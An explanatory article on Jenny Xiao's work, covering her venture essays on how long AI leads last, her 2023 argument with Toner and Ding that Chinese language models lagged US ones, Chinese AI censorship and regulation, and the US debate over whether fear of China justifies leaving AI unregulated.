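# Jenny Xiao on China's AI Capabilities and the Case for US Regulation

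## Who is Jenny Xiao, and what has she written about the AI industry?

Jenny Xiao is a political scientist and former OpenAI researcher who now invests in AI startups as a partner at Leonis Capital, a small venture capital firm in San Francisco. In June 2023, she, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models trailed American ones by years, and that fear of China was therefore a poor reason to leave AI unregulated in the United States. Most of her writing since then is for founders and investors, but it focuses on a closely related question, how long a technical lead in AI lasts.

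### Career

A CV from Xiao's student years lists her full name as Jenny Wenquan Xiao. She earned a degree in political science and American studies at the University of Hong Kong, spent the summer of 2020 as a fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and began a doctorate in political science at Columbia University that September. By then she had already published commentaries on the contest over computer chips and on "military-civil fusion", China's policy of moving technology between civilian firms and the military.

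According to Fortune's *OpenAI Researcher turned VC on what we’re missing on the AI Bubble* (2026), Xiao left her doctoral programme to join OpenAI, but she did complete the Ph.D. Columbia's repository records the degree and has held her dissertation since March 2025. *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* examines how governments invest in new technologies, how rival governments respond, and how each side judges the other's strength. One paper uses a game-theoretic model to argue that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to erode rather than when it is greatest. On this account, Washington restricted chip exports because China was nearing independence in chips, and a drive for self-sufficiency can provoke the coercion it is meant to prevent. Another paper uses over 11,000 Chinese military publications to study the effect of the 2016 release of AlphaGo,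 Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Xiao estimated how much the military would have published on AI without AlphaGo, and found that it actually published significantly more. She concluded that the Chinese military read an American-owned company's product as a signal of American power.

Her part in the origins of Leonis is less clear. Fortune says she left OpenAI to cofound the firm one week after ChatGPT's debut, which would be December 2022. But Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025) dates the firm to 2021, and Leonis Capital's announcement of its second fund names Jay Zhao, a longtime venture investor, as the founder, who then "teamed up with" Xiao. Business Insider's *The questions Leonis Capital investors ask to see if a startup's tech* calls Zhao her cofounder. The firm's wording probably deserves the most weight, though it doesn't say when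 she joined and leaves open whether she worked with Zhao while still at OpenAI. The firm and Bloomberg Law both put the second fund at $25 million, after a first fund of $10 million, while Business Insider gives a figure of $40 million.

Xiao writes as an investor with a stake in AI companies. Leonis mostly invests in young firms that build applications on other companies' models, and its backers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. In her essays, Xiao presents several of Leonis's portfolio companies as good examples.

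### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language; ChatGPT runs on such models. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text, and it requires large numbers of specialised chips. Governments can target training compute because they can restrict the sale of chips far more easily than the spread of ideas. The export controls in the dispute over China are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to Chinese buyers.

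A frontier model is among the most generally capable models available at the time. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify because the parameters are published. Xiao and her co-authors usually call these models "open source". Other developers keep the parameters private and sell access, either through a product such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

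### What is a lead worth?

Xiao has written about the AI industry since October 2023 in *The Thesis by Leonis*, Leonis Capital's newsletter for founders and other investors. Zhao shares the byline on every post in the firm's archive up to May 2025, so the positions are the firm's as much as hers.

Xiao and Zhao wrote the first part of Leonis Capital's *Zero or Hero* in March 2025, when SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was valuing OpenAI at $300 billion and Elon Musk had offered $97 billion for it. Investors usually value a software company by multiplying its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly income from continuing customers, by a number that reflects growth, margins and customer loyalty. Xiao and Zhao objected that this method assumes gradual change, as when a conventional software firm with a stronger rival might lose a tenth of its customers in a year. They argued that a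 company selling access to an LLM can lose nearly all its value once an open-weight model performs as well, because customers can switch easily and the free model caps the price. They called this point the "zero-value threshold".

How soon a company reaches it depends on how fast open-weight models catch up. Xiao and Zhao put the lag at 5 to 22 months, centred on about a year. It was 5 months on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, and 16 to 25 months on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. They took the shorter lags on newer tests as a sign that open-weight models were catching up faster, and concluded that a company without a plan to stay at least six months ahead was probably already in trouble.

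To put a price on the danger they added a displacement factor, D, which runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability that a company's core product becomes a commodity:

Value = ARR × multiple × (1 − D)

They also lowered the multiples, reasoning that LLM developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before they earn anything, and have thinner margins and a weaker hold on customers than software firms. They gave a technical leader a multiple of 15 to 20 and a D of 0.1 to 0.2, and a company just short of displacement a multiple of 4 to 6 and a D of 0.6 to 0.8.

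For OpenAI they assumed revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025. The optimistic case combined a multiple of 20 with a D of 0.1, so $11.6 billion × 20 × 0.9, or $208.8 billion. The pessimistic case used 15 and 0.2, so $11.6 billion × 15 × 0.8, or $139.2 billion. (The essay misprints the revenue in that line as $3.7 billion, which would give $44.4 billion.) The midpoint is $174 billion, well short of SoftBank's price. The gap was far wider for smaller developers:

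| Company | Market valuation, March 2025 | Leonis estimate | Market price as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $300 billion | $174 billion | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | $61.5 billion | $33 billion | 1.9 |
| Mistral (France) | $6.4 billion | $773 million | 8.3 |
| Cohere (Canada) | $5.5 billion | $128 million | 43 |

The verdict on OpenAI depends less on displacement than Xiao and Zhao suggest. Even if D is zero, meaning that no open-weight model ever threatens the company, the optimistic case comes to only $232 billion. It falls short of $300 billion because the multiple is capped at 20 and applied to a single year's revenue, although the company was growing by more than 200% a year. D also has weaknesses. It is a probability with no time period, and Xiao and Zhao call their values rough estimates. They also count weak customer loyalty twice, as a reason for a lower multiple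 and as a reason displacement is so abrupt. For Mistral and Cohere, however, D accounts for much of the result.

Investors have since paid higher prices for AI companies. In October 2025, OpenAI employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Jobbi's 2026 list of startups puts Mistral's valuation at €11.7 billion, at least fifteen times the Leonis estimate. High prices can't refute the essay's thesis that investors overpay, and revenues have grown in the meantime. But the essay described collapses within months, and Mistral, which it considered close to collapse, went on to raise money at a higher valuation.

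The premise about short leads has held up better. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the model capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for roughly a year from March 2023, and the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months. The index includes both closed and open-weight models, so it shows how briefly any one model leads but gives little evidence of how fast free models catch up. The firm has qualified its view on how well free models have caught up. In January 2026, Leonis Capital's *Our Predictions for 2026* (2026) said that open-weight models had in effect closed the quality gap for 80 to 90% of business uses, but acknowledged in a footnote that the gap on complex tasks was persistent and could be widening.

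### Specialised and general applications

Liang Wu, a researcher at Harvard Business School, co-wrote the second part of Leonis Capital's *Zero or Hero* with Xiao and Zhao in April 2025. This part applies the same formula to companies that build products on top of LLMs. These companies are at risk because the developer of the underlying model can add the features they sell, leaving them with little else to offer. The standard example is Jasper, which sold a tool for writing marketing copy and lost ground once general chatbots could do the same.

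The essay sorts applications by how specialised the market is and how hard the product is to build. General and simple products, such as summarisers and basic image editors, are displaced first, because demand for them is wide and model developers can copy them easily. Specialised but simple products last until their market grows large enough to attract attention, and the three authors thought most specialised applications of the day were of this kind. General but difficult products last longer. The authors put the coding tool Cursor and the search engine Perplexity in this group, but said their leads were "quickly shrinking". The safest products are both specialised and difficult, such as Harvey, which works inside law firms' procedures, and Hippocratic AI, whose voice agents have to meet healthcare safety standards. In such fields, errors carry liability, regulators set conditions, and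 useful data stay private. The last fifth of the work takes five to ten times as long as the rest, and customers come to trust the product during that stage.

The essay's argument gives more weight to difficulty than to specialisation, so its subtitle oversimplifies by contrasting "vertical" (specialised) applications that survive with "horizontal" (general) ones that might collapse. In the essay's example, the usual method values a company with $10 million in ARR and a multiple of 10 at $100 million. After adjusting for D, that value falls to $10 million for a generic assistant with a D of 0.9 and $80 million for a healthcare product with a D of 0.2.

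Their main example was software that acts as a junior salesperson. 11x, a startup that sells such software, had reportedly reached $10 million in annual recurring revenue and raised money at a valuation of about $350 million, while 70 to 80% of the companies that tried its product left after three months. The essay gave such companies a D of 0.7 to 0.9. With a multiple of 10, that would make 11x worth $10 million to $30 million.

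The forecast of survival has held so far for Harvey, which Jobbi lists at $11 billion, but the forecast of collapse has not come true for the most prominent general products. Jobbi has Cursor in talks at $50 billion and Perplexity at $20 billion, and The Information has since reported that Nvidia was discussing an investment in Perplexity at more than $30 billion. These figures are funding valuations, and Xiao and her co-authors warned in the essay that early enthusiasm can be mistaken for durable revenue. They also reported, against their own thesis, that some lawyers whose firms paid for Harvey still preferred ChatGPT. Investors continue to debate the forecast. MVP's *Building the Case for Vertical AI* discusses a recent essay in which Joe Schmidt of the venture firm a16z draws much the same division as Xiao and her co-authors.

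### The Leonis AI 100 and the predictions for 2026

In November 2025 Leonis Capital published the Leonis AI 100, a comparison of what it considered the most important AI startups of the year. Xiao and Zhao told Business Insider that one main finding was that the strongest founders "build just ahead of the next technical breakthrough". They design a product that current models cannot quite support and wait for the next release to make it work. This complements *Zero or Hero*, since the release that wipes out one product can make another possible. A list of prominent companies is a poor test of the idea, though, because it is unlikely to include founders who bet on a breakthrough that never came.

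The January 2026 predictions essay, also by Xiao, Wu and Zhao, begins with the firm's mistakes. In October 2023, Xiao and Zhao had expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, to power the next generation of software. The firm now judged that agents had "largely flopped" in 2025 because they lacked the infrastructure to keep track of long tasks and recover from errors, and it admitted to having shared too much of the optimism. The second part of *Zero or Hero* had cited a trend suggesting that agents could manage a full working day's task by 2027. The optimism looks more early than wrong, since by late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks of that length.

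Xiao has said that investors are three to five years behind researchers. According to the essay, public narratives about AI trail reality by 12 to 24 months because people follow product launches and test scores, which record changes that have already happened. People also overrate technical progress and underrate how slow institutions are. This is a reason not to infer a national lead too quickly from a leaderboard.

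Each of the three predictions comes with a test, due by the end of 2026:

- At least three organisations that train no LLMs of their own will have topped major AI leaderboards, by building better software around existing models. The precedent is Poetiq, a team of fewer than ten people that in December 2025 became the first to pass 50% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, at about half the cost per task of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.
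- At least one leading developer will keep a frontier capability inside its own products, and out of its API, for six months or more. The firm calculated that open-weight models had become about 6.7 times cheaper over two years and closed ones only 2.8 times, which leaves less profit in selling access.
- At least one AI startup with $50 million or more in ARR will confirm that most of its revenue comes from charging for results, and not per user or per unit of use. Intercom, a customer-service software company, already charged 99 cents for each query its AI resolved, but still earned most of its money from ordinary subscriptions.

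The tests are unusually concrete for an investor's newsletter, though the second is awkward to score because a capability released after June 2026 cannot complete its six months before the deadline. The third depends on a company choosing to disclose how it earns its money. Sierra, a customer-service startup with $100 million in annual recurring revenue and a mix of pricing methods, had not done so when the essay appeared.

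## How far behind did Xiao and her co-authors judge Chinese AI to be in 2023, and on what evidence?

Xiao, Toner and Ding's June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", put Chinese LLMs at least two or three years behind the best American ones, an estimate taken from Chinese researchers. Some of the article's detail came from a study that Ding and Xiao had published in April 2023, which was noticeably more favorable to the Chinese models.

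### The study of 26 models

Ding and Xiao (2023) wrote *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They examined 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, aiming to cover the most significant language models and multimodal models (which handle images or video as well as text), as judged by parameter count and training compute. For each, they recorded who built and funded it, what data and chips it used, how it scored on standard tests, and who could access it. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs, some of whom had worked on the models, and read Chinese press coverage and online discussions.

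The 26 models are more varied than the study's title suggests. Several generate images or video, and one, ConSERT, has only 345 million parameters and took a few minutes to train on a single chip. Counts across all 26 are therefore weak evidence about the few that competed with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 predecessor to ChatGPT.

Ding and Xiao judged the best Chinese models "not far behind" the West's, based on their size and test results, but warned that models trained in different languages are hard to compare. They treated size as a rough proxy for performance. Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters and Inspur's Yuan 1.0 had 245 billion, against 175 billion for GPT-3. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, and some Chinese developers reported that their image generators had achieved better results than OpenAI's DALL-E.

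Neither ground is strong. Ding and Xiao themselves noted that DeepMind's results with its Chinchilla model showed that training data may matter as much as model size, which makes parameter count a poor measure of capability. A record score on SuperGLUE shows that a model can answer set questions about a text, but not that it can hold a useful conversation.

### Training compute

PanGu-α had 18% more parameters than GPT-3 but used only about a fifth of the training compute. Ding and Xiao put the figures at 796 petaFLOP/s-days for PanGu-α and 3,650 for GPT-3. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ calculations. According to Ding and Xiao, PanGu-α used less compute because Huawei's team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens.

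The figure of 796 comes from Inspur's paper on its own model, *Yuan 1.0* (2021), where GPT-3's total is 3,640. Inspur's method flatters the two Chinese models. Training normally takes about six calculations per parameter per token, and GPT-3's total fits that rule. Inspur counted eight for PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0, because their developers saved memory by discarding intermediate results and working them out again. The repeated work keeps chips busy but teaches the model nothing more. Multiplying by six-eighths puts all three on the same footing:

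| Model | Parameters | Compute as Inspur gave it (petaFLOP/s-days) | Compute counted as for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3,640 | 3,640 |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 796 | 597 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245 billion | 4,095 | 3,071 |

By this count, PanGu-α used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Yuan 1.0, which Ding and Xiao cited as a Chinese model that surpassed GPT-3, used about 84%.

Their other example of a model that matched GPT-3 was Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, but they misread the source. The calculation they relied on, in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021), is for training GPT-3. The table in their study gives a much lower figure for Titan, and it also contains errors. It lists 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations for the earlier ERNIE 3.0. *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) reports that the model had 10 billion parameters and trained on 375 billion tokens, which implies roughly 2.3 × 10²² calculations, nearly ten thousand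 times as many. For PanGu-α, the table implies 675 petaFLOP/s-days while the text gives 796, but both figures are far below GPT-3's.

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives a training schedule that works out to about 400 billion tokens, ten times the number Ding and Xiao used. If Huawei had completed it, the model would have used more compute than GPT-3. The team may have cut the schedule short, since Zeng and colleagues called their models "still under-trained" and reported that performance was still improving when training ended. The comparison with GPT-3 is probably right in direction, but the discrepancy in token counts makes it less certain.

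Alibaba's PLUG model was also short of compute. The company planned to train it for 120 days on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, but cut the run to 35 days.

### The evidence in *Foreign Affairs*

The June article based its main estimate on conversations with Chinese AI researchers, who thought their country's LLMs trailed by two or three years and "perhaps even more". Xiao, Toner and Ding did not name these researchers or say how many there were. They also wrote that Chinese labs mostly reproduced and adjusted work published abroad, so a slowdown elsewhere would slow China too.

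Their main example of hype was WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-sponsored lab, announced in the summer of 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. *Forbes* called it "bigger, stronger, faster AI". But the total covered several models. In their April study, Ding and Xiao listed a language model, an image generator and two multimodal models released under that name, and could find no paper that clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters.

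Baidu's Ernie Bot, promoted as China's answer to ChatGPT, was the second example. Baidu showed only prerecorded demonstrations at the launch, and early users found that the chatbot struggled with basic maths and translation. The third example was a literature review of about 200 pages. The Beijing Academy published it in 2022, seven months after more than 100 Stanford researchers published a similar one. Within weeks, a Google researcher found that large sections were plagiarised. Chinese journalists suspected that senior staff had handed the writing to graduate students, giving some as little as a week to write a whole section.

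Some of these cases are stronger evidence of a lag than others. WuDao 2.0 shows that parameter count is a poor way to rank models. Ernie Bot is direct evidence of a lag, but only for one product in its first weeks. The plagiarism shows that a lab was under pressure to publish, but it is weak evidence of how good the lab's models were.

The evidence on hardware is firmer. Of the 26 models in the April study, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and three used only Chinese chips. It does not identify the hardware for the other six. Chinese chips were several generations behind, so the labs depended on a supplier that Washington could cut off. In mid-2023, however, they could still legally rent advanced American chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

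### From "not far behind" to "years, not months"

In April, Ding and Xiao called the top Chinese models "not far behind". In a June article with Toner, they wrote that China trailed by "years, not months". The article drew on the April research but did not mention the earlier assessment or explain the change.

The estimates differ partly because they measured different things. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from that same June, Ding said that Chinese labs had taken about one and a half to two years to produce models that performed as well as GPT-3. The researchers behind the other June estimate were judging how far Chinese labs were behind the best American models of the day. No Chinese lab had yet matched those models, so their estimate was partly a forecast.

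The leading models had also improved. The newest models in the April study date from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Ding attributed ChatGPT's improvement over GPT-3 less to scale than to InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using human feedback to make a model follow instructions. He had seen nothing similar among the 26 Chinese models. A Chinese lab could therefore have caught up with GPT-3 and still been well behind in 2023. This is probably the largest part of the explanation, but it is an inference, because the article never mentions GPT-4.

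The June article's claims were also firmer. In April, Ding and Xiao wrote that WuDao 2.0's scores were "not necessarily comparable" with GPT-3's, because the testers may have worded their questions differently. The June article stated that the wording made WuDao 2.0 look stronger than it was. It also described WuDao 2.0 as combining the predictions of several models, whereas the April study had described a family of separate models. An article written to persuade policymakers leaves less room for such qualifications, but the evidence had not become stronger since April.

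The 2023 evidence supports a lag of about one and a half to two years in matching GPT-3 and an unknown but probably longer one in matching GPT-4. "Years, not months" was a reasonable reading of this evidence, but the estimate of "at least two or three years" depended on interviews that no outsider can check.

### Why censorship is hard to build into a language model

Xiao and her co-authors also argued in the article that state censorship would hold back Chinese developers. Censors of a social network or a search engine deal with text that already exists, and can delete a post or block a page. An LLM writes new text for every request, and some of the text it learned from is critical of the Communist Party. What it learned about a forbidden subject is spread across billions of parameters, so an engineer cannot simply find and remove it.

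Developers have to work indirectly. *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, a test by Yu that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in early 2024, described two methods that Chinese companies probably combine. The first is further training that steers the model towards approved answers. The second is a keyword filter that checks the user's question and the model's reply, and makes the user restart the conversation if it finds a sensitive term. Training a model to avoid one topic can also make it evasive about neighbouring ones, and a filter blocks harmless uses of a word along with political ones. Xiao, Toner and Ding called such methods "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". They expected Chinese companies to err on the side of caution, since a mistake could have serious consequences for them.

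Xiao recalled a Chinese chief executive joking to her in private that the country's LLMs could not even count to ten, because that would involve saying eight and nine, and 89 suggests the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The joke comes from one unnamed person, but it accurately describes the problem with keyword filters. The article also cited users who felt that XiaoIce, a chatbot that began at Microsoft, had become less capable over time, perhaps because of added restrictions.

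Yu's test gives some idea of how much censorship harms a model's answers. She put political statements and open-ended questions to four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qianwen, Baichuan, DeepSeek and Yi). For all but Yi, she compared the version on the company's Chinese platform with the less restricted one on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models. Censorship harmed some answers. Asked whether China has the rule of law, Qianwen gave a sensible answer on Hugging Face but a partly nonsensical one on its Chinese platform, with a stray reference to "tomato trade". DeepSeek's website tended to give short replies that echoed the government's position. But on questions that did not trigger the censors, Yu found the best Chinese models close behind ChatGPT, and she concluded that China had struck a "functional balance" between control and quality. Her test was small and almost entirely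 about politics, where censorship was most likely to do damage. It provides no evidence that censorship makes a model worse at mathematics or programming.

### What became of the rules

Two sets of rules worried Xiao, Toner and Ding. The first concerned "deep synthesis", the Chinese government's term for text, images and other media generated by algorithms. Three government bodies issued these rules in November 2022, effective 10 January 2023, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022). The rules require providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products. The three took this to mean that a company would be held responsible for any output that contradicted the party line.

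The second was a draft on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published for comment in April 2023. Toner knew the text well, having helped translate it into English (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). The draft required a model's output to be "true and accurate", and developers had to be able to ensure that their training data were too. No developer could literally meet these requirements, because LLMs learn from billions of sentences, including fiction, opinion and mistakes, and are prone to inventing facts even when the data are sound.

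The government dropped most of this within three months. The final text took effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the public |
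| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take "effective measures" to increase them |
| Forbidden output | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt action, which may include retraining, with no fixed deadline |
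| Fines under the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though other laws may impose them |

The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) described the result as more tolerant of immature services and more concerned with encouraging innovation. The political controls were unchanged, so output still had to uphold "core socialist values", and any service able to influence public opinion still had to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms.

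Ding had predicted almost exactly this in his June interview. He expected the government to relax the rules on training data, as it had often done with earlier drafts, but to keep holding companies responsible for political content. The *Foreign Affairs* article published under his name that month identified the text as a draft but didn't mention that the government tends to soften such drafts. He also guessed that the burden might push companies away from public chatbots and towards business software, but chatbots multiplied.

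Regulation slowed Chinese companies at first. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, a commentary from a German think tank that studies China, attributed the country's late start to heavy regulatory requirements. The first eight approved LLMs reached the public only in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's debut. Approvals then sped up. Yu counted 40 approved models and applications in early 2024, and by the time MERICS wrote, 117 LLMs had been approved and many were competitive on international leaderboards. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from the university's AI institute, later called Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition. The rules delayed products by some months but were not the lasting impediment that Xiao, Toner and Ding had thought possible, though nobody knows how much faster the companies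 would have moved without them.

The exemption for research probably explains much of this, since a lab can train and test a model without approval and needs it only when it opens a service to the Chinese public. The government has also turned broad demands into targets that companies can meet. A national standard in force since November 2025, translated as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) by a Georgetown University research centre, replaces the idea of guaranteed truth with sampling:

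- Developers may not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" content.
- At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to infringing copyright.
- For safety assessments, companies are to keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.
- They are also to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should *not* refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

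The last item addresses the sledgehammer problem, because a model that avoids every mention of Chinese politics would fail it. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which may help explain why its targets are within reach. CSET doubted that the government could enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and often release new models.

Beijing has kept adding rules, however. In December 2025 the internet regulator asked for comments on draft rules for AI services that imitate human conversation and companionship. The draft would require providers to train their models on data that conform to core socialist values, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Read literally, that requirement is as sweeping as the April 2023 demand for truthful data.

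## Why did they think fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate AI?

According to the race argument, regulating AI in the United States would let China take the lead. Xiao, Toner and Ding replied that China was too far behind, and too constrained at home, for American rules to have that effect. Only part of their reply depends on how long the American lead is.

### The race argument in 2023

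Xiao, Toner and Ding quoted three people from the technology industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that one "peril" of regulation was slowing American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress". Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, said that month that the United States was in a "relatively precarious position" and had to move fastest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, claimed in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation".

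Altman, however, supported regulation. He had proposed an AI agency with the power to license the most capable AI systems and withdraw the licence, along with safety tests and independent audits. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows that Senator Peter Welch then asked what dangers Congress should bear in mind when it set up an AI agency, and Altman named the loss of speed as a risk to avoid in designing it. Schmidt was also open to rules. He opposed a six-month pause in developing advanced AI because "it will simply benefit China", Fortune (2023) reported, but wanted everybody to meet soon to discuss "appropriate guardrails".

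### The reply

Xiao, Toner and Ding gave six main reasons for rejecting the argument:

1. China was years behind.
2. Chinese labs depended on research from abroad. The three compared them to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would lose speed if the leaders did.
3. Chinese companies faced heavier rules than American ones, as well as censorship, a shortage of advanced chips and a weak economy.
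4. Regulation might not slow American companies, because carefully designed rules need not obstruct innovation.
5. Americans had overestimated rivals before. During the Cold War, inflated estimates of Soviet strength led US officials to make policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", and neither gap existed.
6. AI companies were asking for rules, whereas social media companies had resisted them.

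They wanted Congress to make the main principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework enforceable, since companies are free to ignore both. The three left open where to house new regulatory powers, what outside auditors should do, what companies should disclose, and who should be liable when something goes wrong. Those choices largely determine what a law would cost the industry, so the article didn't give enough detail to estimate how much delay its proposal would cause.

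### How much depends on the size of the gap?

The online essay *Regulate or Compete?* separates two questions that the race argument combines: whether regulation slows innovation, and whether the American lead is long enough to absorb the slowdown. Fear of China is a poor reason not to regulate if either regulation causes no delay or the lead is long enough to withstand some.

The claim that good rules need not slow anyone down would hold no matter how large the gap between US and Chinese AI is. But Xiao and her co-authors supported this claim least, giving no example of a rule that had left innovation unharmed. The burdens on Chinese companies affect whether the gap will grow or shrink, whatever its present size. Chinese labs' dependence on foreign research matters only while they are behind.

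The Cold War analogy is a reason to check claims about a rival's strength, but it cannot show that any particular claim is false. Americans have also underestimated Chinese AI. The journal American Affairs says the release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025 surprised them.

A simple model shows where the gap matters. Suppose rules delay American companies by D months, and a share s of that delay passes on to Chinese companies because they build on American work. The American lead then shrinks by D(1 − s) months. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

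| Delay to US companies (D) | Share passed on to China (s) | A 30-month lead becomes | A 6-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | 18 months | China leads by 6 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 24 months | 0 |
| 12 months | 0.9 | 28.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 29.5 months | 5.5 months |

Rules that only slightly reduce a long lead can eliminate a short one. If half of the delay to American companies is passed on to Chinese companies, rules would have to delay American companies by five years to use up a 30-month lead, but by only one year to use up a 6-month lead.

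The model treats s as fixed, which is probably its worst simplification. A lab that is 30 months behind still has a long backlog of American work to reproduce, so a slowdown at the frontier might not affect it for some time, and until then it would narrow the gap. Chinese labs' dependence on foreign research therefore offers the least short-run protection when the American lead is long, although that is also when the United States needs it least.

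A single figure for D also doesn't distinguish research from products, and a rule can delay a release without delaying the research behind it. The model leaves out any harm that the rules prevent and export controls, which may lengthen the lead. It doesn't assign a value to being ahead.

### Objections

That last omission matters to people who think a lead is worth protecting because a country can lose it. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "essential for the United States to maintain a decisive lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Schmidt told the think tank CEPA that Western mistakes could leave the West "permanently behind". If he is right, even a small risk of losing the lead is a serious concern.

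One answer is that Washington can protect the US lead without exempting American companies from rules. Moolenaar was talking about the smuggling of advanced chips, which is a matter for export controls. But this answer is weaker for rules that place a heavy burden on companies, and it gets weaker as the gap with China narrows.

The word "regulation" covers both kinds. A six-month pause would delay development by six months. Schmidt's example in the CEPA interview was the EU's proposed AI law, which he said would bar AI from critical infrastructure unless the system could explain itself, something no system could then do. The Next Web (2026) describes a far milder state bill from a Republican. It applied only to developers that used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and it capped penalties at $1 million, but the White House still treated it as a grave threat. Xiao, Toner and Ding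 defended regulation in general against people who feared it, but neither position is very informative unless it refers to a specific rule.

### Did the industry keep asking for rules?

The claim that AI companies wanted regulation has held up worst. Their support was never strong evidence that rules would be harmless, because large companies can benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals more. Gary Marcus, a scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, warned the senators about this.

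Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from what he had said two years earlier. He now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". According to Tech Policy Press, when a senator asked about having NIST set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful".

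Parts of the industry had used the race argument before then. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race, and OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the federal government's AI plan. Transformer has a stake in this debate. It discloses that its main funder has also funded CSET, the research centre where Toner works.

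The largest campaign came from Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised more than $100 million and spent $10 million of that pushing for a federal law to override state AI laws. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* quotes the fund's argument that a patchwork of state rules would "slow us in the race against China". Its advocacy arm was willing to accept a federal override without any new federal consumer protections specific to AI. A new regulatory agency had been the first item on Altman's list in 2023, but the industry praised the White House's March 2026 legislative plan partly for avoiding one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

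The requests of 2023 would have looked less dependable if viewed over a longer period. Xiao, Toner and Ding contrasted AI companies with Facebook. They said its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned Congress in 2018 that a breakup would strengthen Chinese rivals. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, traces the warning to Zuckerberg's private notes for a hearing, which a press photographer captured. It also lists similar appeals to China in later fights over antitrust and privacy law.

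### The race argument in US policy

President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's success proved Trump right to revoke it, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. This was the same race argument made in 2023, but Sacks could point to a stronger Chinese competitor.

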